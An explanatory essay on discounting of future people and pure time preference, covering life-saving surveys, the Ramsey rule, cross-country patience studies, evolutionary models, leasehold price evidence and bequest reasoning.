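# Neglect of future generations and pure time preference in human choices

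## What it means to discount future people

People often give less weight to the welfare of future people than to that of people alive now. Economists call this discounting and state it as a rate per year. Much of it occurs because the future is uncertain, later generations will probably be richer, and most people care more about their families than about strangers. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for such causes, when a person values a benefit less only because it comes later. The opposing view, temporal neutrality, is that equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

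One survey question shows how hard it is to tell pure time preference from other reasons for favouring the present. In late 1990, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in Maryland and described two pollution programmes that cost the same, only one of which the government could afford. Program A would save 100 lives now. In one version of the question, Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, designed the survey with the University of Maryland. The institute's article *Discounting Human Lives* reports that 68% of the people who heard that version chose Program A.

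Choosing A implies a steep discount only if the person had no other reason for the choice. Such a person must value lives 25 years later at less than half as much as earlier ones, which takes a discount rate above 2.8% a year. But the respondents had many other reasons, and the interviewers asked for them.

### Reasons that are not pure time preference

Some people doubt that the later lives will be saved. A future government could cancel Program B, or the forecast of 200 deaths could turn out wrong. Anyone who puts B's chance of success below one half expects it to save fewer than 100 people, and so prefers A without discounting anyone.

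About a third of respondents said that technological progress would make lives easier to save in the future than in the present. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), the academic paper from the same project, looked at people who chose the present programme and then chose it again when the interviewer raised the number of future lives. Of these, 47% explained that future lives "will be saved some other way". They rejected the premise of the question, because they thought A would save 100 people and the other 200 would be saved anyway.

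If our descendants will be richer than we are, that is a strong reason to discount money, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. It is a much weaker reason to discount lives, because death is no less bad for the rich. Wealth matters here only because rich people can pay for more of their own protection.

Extinction would leave nobody for Program B to save. This risk hardly matters over 25 years, but it matters more over longer spans. If humanity faces a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is alive after 100 years is about 90%, and after 10,000 years it is about 0.005%. A planner who gave all welfare full weight would still multiply future welfare by these probabilities, which gives the same results as a pure time preference of 0.1% a year. But the planner's discount, unlike a pure time preference, would shrink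 if the world became safer.

Closeness to particular people can also lead people to discount future lives. Respondents with children under 18 at home discounted lives 25 or more years away more steeply than other respondents did, but showed no such difference at 5 or 10 years. Resources for the Future interprets this as parents wanting to protect their children while they are still children. That is partiality towards certain people, and it favours the near future because those people are in it.

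The remaining reason to prefer the 100 to the 200 is simply that the 200 would be saved later. To isolate it, suppose that both programmes are certain to work, that nothing else will save either group, that everyone involved is a stranger and equally well off, and that humanity survives. Somebody who still prefers the 100 has a pure time preference. The Maryland question controlled for almost none of this. Another third of respondents said that today's problems are more pressing, which could express pure time preference or just a belief about the facts. Answers also depend heavily on how such questions are worded. When the decision researcher Shane Frederick (2003) varied the wording, many formats revealed no preference for the present generation.

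### Money and welfare, oneself and others

The US Environmental Protection Agency showed a related confusion when it moved to ban asbestos products. It discounted the future costs of the ban but not the future lives saved. Analysts at the Office of Management and Budget objected to the mismatch, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the regulations, partly for the same reason.

People discount future money because money can earn interest. At 5% interest, 61 cents deposited today grows to a dollar in ten years, so a dollar due in ten years is worth 61 cents now. The 5% is the discount rate, and 0.61 is the discount factor, the weight given to the later dollar. A year of healthy life can't be deposited to earn interest, so this reason for discounting doesn't apply to it. A government can invest its money and buy more safety later, which affects when it should spend but doesn't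 determine how much a later death matters.

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes two kinds of discounting that are often conflated. One may discount a future outcome because it will produce less welfare, as when a dollar goes to a richer person, or one may discount the welfare itself. Only the latter can be pure time preference. He also distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive then. People who spend their pension early bear the consequences themselves, while those who leave a leaking waste dump to the next century pass the consequences on to others.

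Reasons for discounting one's own future may not justify discounting future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person can reasonably care less about their distant future self because fewer of their present hopes and ideals will survive by then. His argument depends on the ties between one person's present and later selves, and strangers in the next century have no such ties to anyone now living. It also describes people's actual behavior poorly. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a research review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), mentions a single study that tested it, in which people who expected to change a lot in the next five years did not discount money any more steeply than people who expected to stay the same.

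The line between one's own future and other people's is not always clear. In *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2007), pointed out that writers on climate change routinely assign the costs of 2100 to "future generations", although children already alive have a reasonable chance of seeing that year. Discounting those costs therefore partly means discounting harm to people who exist now.

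### The Ramsey rule

To get a single discount rate that accounts for both pure time preference and growth, most governments and climate economists use a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. In the standard framework, which Greaves (2017) sets out in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, multiplies each date's total by a discount factor for welfare, and sums the results. Temporal neutrality is the special case in which that factor is 1 at every date.

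Now suppose the planner can give up a little consumption today in exchange for one extra unit $t$ years from now. How much is it worth giving up? Two things reduce the value of the later unit. The planner's pure time preference, $\delta$, shrinks it by a factor of $e^{-\delta t}$. And if people are richer by then, the unit adds less to their welfare. When consumption grows at rate $g$, and each 1% rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra unit by $\eta$ per cent, this second effect shrinks it by $e^{-\eta g t}$. Multiplying the two gives $e^{-(\delta + \eta g)t}$, so the rate at which the planner should discount consumption is

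$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

- $r$ is the discount rate on consumption, in per cent per year.
- $\delta$ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later.
- $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At $\eta = 1$, a person with twice the income gets half as much from an extra dollar. At $\eta = 2$ they get a quarter as much.
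- $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per head.

The best-known dispute over these numbers is between Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, and the American economist William Nordhaus. *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier draft of Greaves's survey, lists their inputs. Stern took $\delta = 0.1\%$, $\eta = 1$ and $g = 1.3\%$, which gives $r = 0.1 + 1 \times 1.3 = 1.4\%$. Nordhaus took $\delta = 1\%$, $\eta = 2$ and $g = 2\%$, which gives $r = 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5\%$. Preventing $1,000 of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and less than $8 at Nordhaus's.

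Most of that gap comes from how rich Nordhaus and Stern each expect later people to be, and how much less an extra dollar would then do for them. Disagreement about how much future people matter explains less of it. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's pure time preference and kept his other inputs, his figure would have risen only to about $18.

So a high discount rate on money is poor evidence of a high pure time preference, and the reverse can hold as well. In recent American work, pure time preference has become very small. According to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 calibration for a near-term rate of 2%, which uses global growth rates, puts pure time preference at 0.20% and $\eta$ at 1.24. Pure time preference is thus a tenth of the rate, and the allowance for growth is the rest.

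The symbol $\rho$ has different meanings in different sources. In the American paper and in Frederick and colleagues' work, it stands for pure time preference. In HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, a report for the British finance ministry, it stands for the whole discount rate on welfare, of which pure time preference is only one component.

### Small rates over long spans

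A constant discount rate compounds, so a rate that has little effect over a decade can remove most of the weight given to welfare a few centuries away. The table shows the weight that one unit of welfare keeps after $t$ years at different annual rates of pure time preference $\delta$, calculated as $1/(1+\delta)^t$.

| Pure time preference | After 25 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
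|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1% a year | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.007 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 2% a year | 0.61 | 0.14 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1 \times 10^{-86}$ |
| 3% a year | 0.48 | 0.05 | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | $4 \times 10^{-129}$ |

In the Maryland question, a respondent with a pure time preference of 1% would count the 200 later lives as 156 and still choose to save them. At 3%, the respondent would count them as 96 and save the 100 instead. Over 10,000 years, even the 1% rate is hard to take seriously, because one death today would outweigh more than $10^{43}$ deaths then, which is some thirty orders of magnitude more than the number of people who have ever lived.

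*Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* gives a weight of 0.05 to effects 100 years away and $1.45 \times 10^{-13}$ to those 1,000 years away. It treats such small weights as a consequence of valuing all policy effects consistently, and sees no cause for alarm. This view is easier to accept when the discount rate mostly reflects growth than when it applies to welfare itself. Whether any pure time preference is morally defensible is a separate question.

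### Constant and declining rates

The table assumes exponential discounting, in which the rate stays the same whatever the delay. Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937 and called its central assumption "completely arbitrary", but the model was simple, and economists adopted it almost at once. A person who discounts exponentially never reverses a plan merely because time has passed, but real people do. Frederick and colleagues give the example of somebody who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. This extra impatience about the present is called present bias. It belongs to a wider pattern, hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate is high for short delays and falls as they lengthen. When the economist Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in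 ten years. The implied yearly rates are 345%, 120% and 19%.

It is less clear how far the decline continues. Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across many studies and found that the downward trend disappeared when they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. The psychologist Daniel Read split a two-year delay into three eight-month periods and found roughly the same rate in each. People discounted more in total when he divided the delay, which can make the rate appear to fall even if people are not especially impatient about the present. For lives, however, Cropper and colleagues found that the mean rate fell from about 8% a year at 25 years to 3% at 100.

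A falling discount rate can arise from uncertainty about danger rather than from impatience, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show in *Why wait?*. Suppose that a promised reward faces some yearly risk of disappearing, and that the person waiting for it thinks the risk averages 5% but might be far lower or higher. Rewards that last for decades are mostly the ones that faced a low risk all along. Under one standard assumption about the spread of risks, the sensible discount rate starts at 5%, falls to 2.5% for a reward 20 years away and is below 1% at 100 years. This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to human choices. The size of the observed rates is harder to explain this way, at least if the danger is death, because they are ten to a hundred times higher than mortality alone predicts.

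For future generations, the shape of the discount curve can matter more than the starting rate. A hyperbolic discounter who begins at 1% a year, with weights of $1/(1 + 0.01t)$, gives welfare 10,000 years away about a hundredth of its full weight, while an exponential discounter who begins at the same rate gives it $6 \times 10^{-44}$. The ratio of $10^{43}$ between the weights of present welfare and welfare 10,000 years away is a fair objection to a constant rate, but it probably describes nobody's actual preferences. Hyperbolic discounting can also lead to repeated delay. People may sincerely want sacrifices for the distant future to begin in thirty years, but when that time comes, they or their successors may want to postpone them again.

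This raises three questions. The first is how widespread the discount on future people is, and how much of it remains after accounting for doubt, growth and kinship. The second is whether an AI system that faithfully serves people now alive would apply their discount to people, animals or possible digital minds that do not yet exist. The answer depends partly on the third question, which is whether the living would still want to discount future welfare after learning more and thinking about it for longer.

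## Choices about money across countries and over centuries

Most of the evidence on how people weigh the future comes from asking them to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum later. Somebody who takes $500 now over $550 in a year is discounting at more than 10% a year, though pure time preference may explain only part of that rate. Still, if people almost everywhere prefer the sooner money, that is a reason to look for a common cause.

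### Patience around the world

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put such questions to 13,629 people in 61 countries with about 76% of the world's population. Each participant first chose between about a tenth of the local average monthly household income now and 10% more in twelve months. For Americans, this was $500 or $550. The later offer then rose to $600 and then $750 for those who took the money now, and fell to $510 and then $505 for those who waited. Similar questions covered payments instead of gains, and gains about ten times as large. Scores ran from 0, for someone who always waits for gains and pays early, to 19, for someone who always takes gains now and pays late.

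People in every country discounted future money. The average score was 10.3, and national means ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Individuals differed much more than countries did, and differences between countries never accounted for more than 20% of the variation in scores.

About 40% of participants discounted gains more steeply than losses, which counts against reading these scores as a simple dislike of delay. One of these participants might choose to receive $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choose to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. If the delay itself made the later gain less valuable, it should also have made the later payment less painful.

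Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, used larger and more representative samples. They surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, typically 1,000 per country, through the 2012 Gallup World Poll. Interviewers asked each person to make five choices between money today and more money in twelve months, and told them to assume no inflation. After each answer, the later sum was adjusted to get closer to the amount that the person valued as much as the money today. The patience measure combined these choices with people's ratings of how willing they were to give something up today for a greater benefit later.

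Only 13.5% of the variation in patience was between countries. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, so the true between-country share is probably higher, but Falk and colleagues are confident that it doesn't exceed half. Average patience still differs by region. Measured in standard deviations across all individuals, it is 0.73 above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia together, 0.49 above in Western Europe, 0.16 below in Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.21 below in South America.

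Ruggeri and colleagues found slightly less discounting in richer countries and more in unequal ones, but a person's income relative to their own country's median didn't predict their score. Inflation had a strong effect where it was very high. This is partly arithmetic. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $110 next year buys what $73 buys today, so choosing $100 now isn't impatience. But the same reasoning should also make people want to put off payments, and in countries with severe inflation the extreme discounting appeared only for gains.

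Falk and colleagues, who asked people to assume no inflation, found a strong link between a country's patience and its income per head. An earlier survey of economics and business students in 45 countries found little or no link between patience and income, inflation or interest rates. Falk's representative samples deserve more weight, because such students are an unusual group in most countries. But the samples can't show whether patience leads to wealth or wealth to patience, since patient people may save and grow rich, and people in rich, stable countries can wait more safely.

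Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021), in *Universal time preference*, tested whether different measures of patience reflect the same thing. They took ten measures from six international studies, including the one by Falk and colleagues. Most came from surveys, but one came from observing how fast people walk, how accurate public clocks are and how quickly post offices serve customers. A single factor explained about 31% of the variation, and they used it to calculate a patience score for 117 countries and regions. The score helps predict schooling and government credit ratings even after allowing for income. Rieger, Wang and Hens warn against using it to rank countries, because those that appear in only one of the studies tend to get extreme scores.

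The common factor explains only 31% of the variation, and some of the measures conflict. Across 43 countries, those where people more strongly endorsed future orientation as a value tended to be less patient on the money questions (a correlation of −0.54). What people think a society should do about the future can evidently differ from what they do with their own money.

Much less evidence comes from small-scale societies. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* (Boyer, Lienard and Xu, 2012) compared Turkana herders in Kenya with city dwellers in Hunan, China, and college students in the United States. Participants chose between sums such as $100 now or $200 in a year, adjusted to local purchasing power. The Turkana discounted most steeply, followed by the Chinese and then the Americans. Only about a hundred people took part in this task, and the groups differed in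 nearly everything, including wealth and schooling. The Turkana also live with drought, cattle raids, theft and predators, so taking the money now may be prudent. The study shows that people in one non-market society also discount, but it can't isolate why.

### Evolutionary explanations

A preference found in so many places may have a biological origin. The best-known attempt to derive a rate of time preference from biology is Rogers (1994), *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*. Rogers assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation changing them would spread. If so, people should trade present for future resources at the rate that leaves their genetic contribution to later generations unchanged.

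Consider a mother who can eat some food now or save it for her daughter. To compare like with like, suppose that the daughter would receive it on reaching her mother's present age, which takes one generation, $T$ years. The food would then do as much for the daughter's survival and reproduction as it would do for the mother's now. But the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so on average the saved food does half as much to spread them. The mother should save only if waiting at least doubles the food. If her discount rate is $\delta$, this means

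$$e^{-\delta T} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and so}\quad \delta = \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

With generations of 30 years, $\delta$ is 0.693 / 30, or 2.3% a year, which Rogers gave as about 2%. He applied this result to the long-term real interest rate because people in a market economy borrow and lend until the interest rate matches their own willingness to wait. Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate equals pure time preference in an economy without growth.

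The factor of one half comes from kinship, and it is linked to time only because daughters are younger than their mothers. It also applies only to things that one person uses up. If a mother leaves a sack of grain to one of her two children, it counts for half. If she leaves a clean well that serves both, it counts for half twice, so there is no discount. In a population of constant size, the number of descendants doubles with each generation while the share of genes that each one carries halves. Kinship therefore gives no reason to discount a good that all of them share, and a stable climate is closer to that kind of good than to one that a single person uses up.

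Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, a published comment on the paper, accepted the basic idea but showed that the 2% doesn't follow. One reason is that the paper's mathematical form doesn't produce behaviour in evolutionary equilibrium. The other is that the equation holds only if mothers save something for when their daughters reach the age the mothers are now, and save up to the point where a little more or less makes no difference. If mothers do better by feeding their daughters in childhood and setting nothing aside for later, the calculation shows only that saving isn't worthwhile and doesn't determine the discount rate.

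Later models start from reproduction and survival instead. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that if each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. The death rate matters because a parent may die before having the later child. The growth rate matters because a child born earlier can have its own descendants sooner, and in a growing population that head start compounds.

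Disasters that kill many people at once raise the discount rate that selection favours. If nobody dies in ordinary years but a famine kills half the population about once every twenty years, deaths average 2.5% a year. Births must add about 3.5% a year to keep the population stable over the long run, because $2^{1/20}$ is about 1.035. In this simple case, selection favours a discount rate of about 3.5%, rather than the 2.5% given by adding population growth to the average death rate. This is still far below the 10% or 20% that many people require to wait a year for money.

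The theories also predict how patience changes with age, and the survey data support these predictions only partly. Rogers expected young adults to discount more steeply than older people. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, likewise found that younger people may be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". The model in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* implies that discounting is steep early in life, lower in the middle and steep again at the end. In the surveys by Falk and colleagues, the middle-aged were the most patient in rich OECD countries, which fits the last model. Elsewhere, patience fell with age, which fits none of the theories well.

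Evolution may also have produced different attitudes to private and collective saving. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) describes an early model by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart of how much one generation saves for the next. In that model, selection favours discounting at the growth rate of the population with which people compete, so people in a population of constant size would not discount. In *A biological theory of social discounting*, Robson and Szentes (2014) modelled a society with private and public capital, assuming that competition between individuals shapes private saving and competition between groups shapes public saving. In their model, the return on private capital settles at least two to three percentage points above the return on public capital, so people are more patient when they decide together than when they save alone.

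Some impatience is unsurprising under these models, but the expected amount differs between them and depends on who benefits from the saving. The models concern resources and reproduction, and none of them implies that people regard a stranger's suffering as less bad because it comes later.

### What home buyers pay for the distant future

Few assets show how people value payments a century away, but homes in England and Wales and in Singapore do. Buyers there can own a home outright, as a freehold, or buy a lease for a fixed term, commonly 99, 125 or 999 years. Leaseholders pay nearly all of the cost at the start, and the home returns to the freeholder when the lease ends. The difference in price between a freehold and an identical home on a 100-year lease is therefore what buyers will pay today for the use of the home from year 100 onwards.

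Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel measured this difference in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2014), a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the following year. They used almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013, and about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. They compared homes sold in the same area at the same time, and adjusted for size, age and other features.

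If rents grow at a steady rate $h$ and buyers discount them at a steady rate $r$, the gap between the two prices, as a share of the freehold price, is

$$\text{gap} = e^{-(r-h)T}$$

where $T$ is the number of years left on the lease. Housing earns a high return, and Giglio and colleagues took a cautious 6.5% a year after inflation, with rents growing at 0.7%. That gives $r - h = 5.8\%$, so a 100-year lease should cost only 0.3% less than a freehold. The actual gaps were many times larger. The table shows them alongside what 5.8% predicts and the value of $r - h$ that would produce each gap, calculated at the midpoint of each range.

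| Years left on the lease | Actual price gap | Gap predicted at 5.8% | Value of $r - h$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 80–99 | 16% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| England and Wales, 100–124 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| England and Wales, 125–149 | 8% | under 0.1% | 1.8% |
| England and Wales, 150–300 | 3% | almost zero | 1.6% |
| Singapore, 96–100 | 11.8% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A single value of 1.9% for the discount rate net of rent growth fits reasonably well. Adding back rent growth of 0.7% gives a discount rate of 2.6%, and Giglio and colleagues conclude that households discount payments more than a century away at less than 2.6%. Because the overall return on housing is high, buyers must discount the next few decades of rent much more steeply than distant rent. Psychological studies find a similar decline in discount rates, though here it can also arise from differences in risk.

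Homes with more than 700 years left on the lease cost about the same as freeholds, which suggests that the discount on shorter leases doesn't come from a general dislike of leases. Tenants didn't pay less for the shorter-lease homes among 29,000 London rental listings, which suggests that those homes weren't worse in some way the sales records don't capture. The homes also didn't take longer to sell or attract a noticeably different kind of buyer. The British figures are harder to interpret because many leaseholders have a legal right to buy more years, and a tribunal can set the price. But Singapore has a similar gap under quite different rules, which makes it less likely that such details explain the result.

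The Ramsey rule gives a rough estimate of how much of the 2.6% rate could be pure time preference. With Stern's inputs, growth accounts for 1.3 points, which leaves at most 1.3 points. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 calibration, growth accounts for 1.8 points, which leaves 0.8. With Nordhaus's inputs, growth accounts for 4 points, more than the whole rate, so his inputs can't describe these buyers.

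Even the 1.3% is probably too high, because rents are risky and part of the 2.6% compensates buyers for that risk. Inflation-protected British government bonds carry very little risk, and those with maturities up to 25 years yielded an average of 1.4% a year between 1998 and 2013. If that rate also held for a century, Stern's inputs would leave 0.1% for pure time preference, and the agency's would leave −0.4%. A negative figure would mean that people prefer later welfare to earlier welfare, which is hard to believe. More likely, the simple rule leaves something out, such as the extra saving people do when they are unsure how fast the economy will grow. Allowing for such saving would raise the estimates somewhat. With the British and American growth allowances, figures of around 1% or less seem plausible, but the data don't support a precise number.

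Home buyers can pay more for a longer lease without caring much about the twenty-second century. A buyer who plans to sell in ten years, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, will still pay more because the next buyer will, and the next buyer can reason in the same way. Each owner gets their money back from the one after, so nobody has to sacrifice anything for people not yet born. The prices show that owners can discount distant income at a low rate when it affects the value of their own property. They are better evidence against a high pure time preference than for any particular attitude to future people.

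### Saving and leaving money to descendants

Leaving money to family is closer to a real sacrifice than answering a survey. A common argument is that if people cared greatly about future generations, they would save a large part of their income for them, and hardly anyone does. Most people spend their money on themselves and their children and give a small share to charity. On this view, the deep concern for the future that people express in surveys is poor evidence of how much they care, because expressing it requires no sacrifice.

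The argument overlooks how rich the descendants are likely to be. Take a parent with one child, and suppose that incomes grow by 1.5% a year while savings earn 2% after inflation. Over 30 years, the child's income will be 1.56 times the parent's, and each dollar saved will become $1.81. The parent cares exactly as much about the child's welfare as about their own, and extra money loses value at the rate $\eta = 1$. With the parent's lifetime income set to 1, the best bequest $b$ maximises

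$$\ln(1 - b) + \ln(1.56 + 1.81\,b)$$

and the answer is $b = 0.07$. A parent with no pure time preference at all would leave 7% of their lifetime income. At $\eta = 2$ they would leave nothing, because the child will already be so much better off.

If $\eta$ is 1 but the parent has a pure time preference of 0.5% a year, the best bequest is again almost exactly zero. A parent with a rate of 5% would also leave nothing. So we can't tell from the absence of a bequest whether a parent discounts their child's welfare slightly or heavily.

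The argument is stronger against people who claim to give nearly full weight to every later generation. Suppose that a family plans for all its descendants without end, with a pure time preference of 0.1%. Its best plan is to spend a fixed share of its total wealth each year, where wealth $W$ includes the present value of everything the family will ever earn:

$$\text{spending} = \left(r - \frac{r - \delta}{\eta}\right) W$$

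At the same interest and growth rates as before, $W$ is 200 times the present year's income. With $\eta = 1$, the family should spend 0.1% of $W$, which is a fifth of its income, and save the other 80%, which almost nobody does. But with $\eta = 2$, the formula implies that the family should spend about twice its income, borrowing from its richer descendants if it could. So actual saving is evidence against a very low pure time preference only for someone who also believes that $\eta$ is close to 1 and that growth will continue.

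People may also save little for distant descendants because one family can't achieve much alone. A person who sets money aside for the year 2300 can't control whether others steal, tax or waste it before then, and can't expect it to affect whether humanity survives. A descendant ten generations on also has up to 1,024 ancestors in the present generation, each of whom can leave the saving to the others. People who save little for these reasons might still vote for a tax that made everyone contribute. Robson and Szentes's 2014 model predicts this kind of gap between private saving and voting, but the result is theoretical and doesn't come from observed votes.

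Bequests can also overstate concern for descendants. Nobody knows how long they will live, so careful people often die with money they had kept for their own old age. Much of what parents give comes earlier, as food, schooling and care. In the model in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, when people discount future resources faster than the population grows, transfers between generations raise the fitness of the whole family line and help to even out differences in impatience between ages. Early transfers may have evolved for this reason. That could explain generosity towards one's own children, but it gives no reason to expect similar generosity towards remote descendants, let alone other people's descendants.

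How people save shows fairly clearly that most put themselves and their close family ahead of strangers who will live centuries from now. But they do the same with living strangers, so it isn't obvious that distance in time has much to do with it.

### The limits of money choices

Almost all of these studies concern what people will give up for their own later benefit, which is a poor guide to how they treat others. In the data of Falk and colleagues, the correlation between countries' average patience and average altruism is −0.01. Boyer and colleagues found that Chinese participants were about as willing as Americans to give up money for other people, but less willing to wait for money. Rieger and colleagues used petrol prices, which depend largely on tax, as a rough measure of how much a country protects the environment. After they adjusted for national income, their patience score explained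 only about one further percentage point of the variation in those prices.

The usual question is seriously flawed even as a measure of people's attitudes to their own future. People who can borrow and save freely should answer it by comparing the offer with the interest rate available to them, whatever their pure time preference. Somebody who owes money on a credit card at 25% does better to take $500 now than $600 in a year, because paying off $500 of debt now saves them $625 in a year. Somebody who can't borrow may need the $500 for rent. Somebody who expects a pay rise has reason to want the money before the rise, when it will make more difference.

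Risk is just as hard to remove, and Ruggeri and colleagues point out that it affects people in unstable surroundings more. Both their study and the one by Falk and colleagues used hypothetical choices, though people usually choose similarly when the money is real. Paying participants would make their answers more reliable, but the answers would still be about their own finances. A person could turn down every later sum that Ruggeri and colleagues offered and still believe that a death a hundred years from now is as bad as a death today.

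## Surveys that ask whether to save lives now or later

Questions about saving strangers' lives avoid one fault of questions about money, because the person answering usually doesn't benefit. The Maryland poll, which offered a choice between saving 100 lives now and 200 in 25 years, was the first of three surveys that the same team ran in 1990 and 1991. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports the results of all three.

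### How many later lives equal one now

The interviewers never asked anyone to name the number of later lives that would match one life today, because people find such questions hard. Each household chose between two programmes, and then chose again after the interviewer had changed the offer. In Maryland, people who picked the 100 lives now heard a larger number of future lives the second time, and people who picked the future programme heard a smaller one. Different households heard different numbers, so the team could work out what share preferred the present programme at each ratio of later lives to present ones. The ratio that splits the households evenly is the median person's exchange rate. If that person counts $N$ lives in $T$ years as equal to one life now, then

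$$\text{yearly discount rate} = \frac{\ln N}{T}$$

| Delay | Later lives equal to one now | Yearly discount rate | Households answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 475 |
| 10 years | 3.1 | 11.2% | 480 |
| 25 years | 6.4 | 7.4% | 462 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 528 |
| 100 years | 44 to 45 | 3.8% | 442 |

The paper's introduction gives a discount rate of 3.4% a year for the 100-year delay, but that figure matches the mean of a fitted curve, not the median. The median person asked for 44 lives saved in 100 years in place of one saved today, which implies a rate of ln 44 / 100, or 3.8% a year. A rate of 3.4% would imply only 30 lives. The three surveys covered about 3,000 households, but some received other questions, so the results on timing come from 2,387 of them.

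Much of the discounting happens in the first few years. A five-year wait more than doubles the number of lives required, while moving the later date from year 50 to year 100 roughly quadruples it, a discount rate of only 2.8% a year. These comparisons are rough because the 5- and 10-year answers come from a national sample, the 50-year answers from the Washington area, and the others from Maryland. But they suggest that people distinguish "now" from "later" more sharply than one later date from another.

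### People who would not trade

Many respondents hardly reacted to the number of future lives. In Maryland, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, and 38% preferred saving 100 now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. In an earlier Resources for the Future paper on the Maryland and Washington polls, the share choosing the present programme stayed at about 44% whether the alternative would save 1,000 or 15,000 lives in 50 years. In the national survey, interviewers asked people who kept choosing the present whether any number of future lives would change their minds. At the ten-year horizon, 12% of the sample said that none would.

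A discount rate poorly describes respondents who choose to save lives now however many could be saved later. Even someone who discounts future lives at 10% a year will switch when the future number gets large enough. Respondents who never switch are either following a rule, such as dealing with today's problems first, or rejecting the premise that the future people will otherwise die.

They also strongly influence the median. At 100 years, half of the respondents chose the present when the ratio was about 44 to one, and 47% still chose it at 70 to one. If another 3% of the sample had refused to trade, the median would have been at least 70 instead of 44.

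The team's earlier paper recalculated the mean rates without the people who thought future lives would be saved some other way. The mean fell from about 8% to 6.5% at 25 years and from about 3% to 2.7% at 100 years. When the team let the rate fall steadily with time, it began at 7% and reached zero after a century. So doubts about the premise explain part of the discount but, by this method, not most of it. The method excludes only people who gave that reason when asked, and some who gave a different reason may have shared the doubt.

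About 10% of respondents chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives. Some said they felt responsible for future generations. Others may have thought the government was already doing enough for the present and too little for the future. Cropper and colleagues couldn't rule that out, because the question didn't say what else the government was doing.

### The reasons people gave

People who always chose the present in the Washington poll gave other reasons besides confidence in technology and the wish to deal with today's problems. Of this group, 15% said the future is uncertain, and between 6% and 7% said the life saved might be their own or a relative's. About 3% said saving people now would mean more people later, presumably because survivors can have children. These last respondents count as heavy discounters in the results, although they chose the present programme for the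 sake of the future.

In the national survey, 40% said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they weren't significantly more likely than others to choose saving lives now. Older people did discount more steeply, by about 0.7 percentage points for every ten years of age at the longer horizons, as one would expect if some were thinking about their own chances of benefiting. Income and education made no difference, which is reassuring, since being short of cash is a reason to want money sooner but not to value a stranger's life less.

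The national survey also asked people to choose between $10,000 now and a larger lottery prize in five or ten years. The median five-year discount rate was 20% for money and 16.8% for lives, and people who always took the money now also discounted lives more steeply. Cropper and colleagues took this as support for the view that governments should discount future lives at the same rate as future costs. But the similarity may partly result from asking both questions in one interview. People who answered the question about lives first gave rates for lives about 20% lower than people who had just answered the one about money, which suggests that some respondents applied their thinking about money to the question about lives.

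In pretests, the team also found that when the written questions named real programmes, such as burning or burying hazardous waste, people reacted to the incinerator and paid little attention to the number of lives. The team therefore removed nearly all the detail. This made the answers more orderly, but respondents had to decide for themselves why the future deaths would happen and whether anyone else would prevent them.

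### Asking about generations instead of dates

Frederick's 2003 survey of 401 respondents tested how much answers depend on the elicitation format, the way a question is put in order to infer a preference. The inferred discount rates varied widely between versions of the life-saving question, and many wordings showed no preference for people now alive. Frederick suggests that each format brings some considerations to mind and suppresses others. A question about "25 years from now" prompts people to think of medical progress and broken promises, while one that sets groups of people side by side encourages them to think about what each group is owed.

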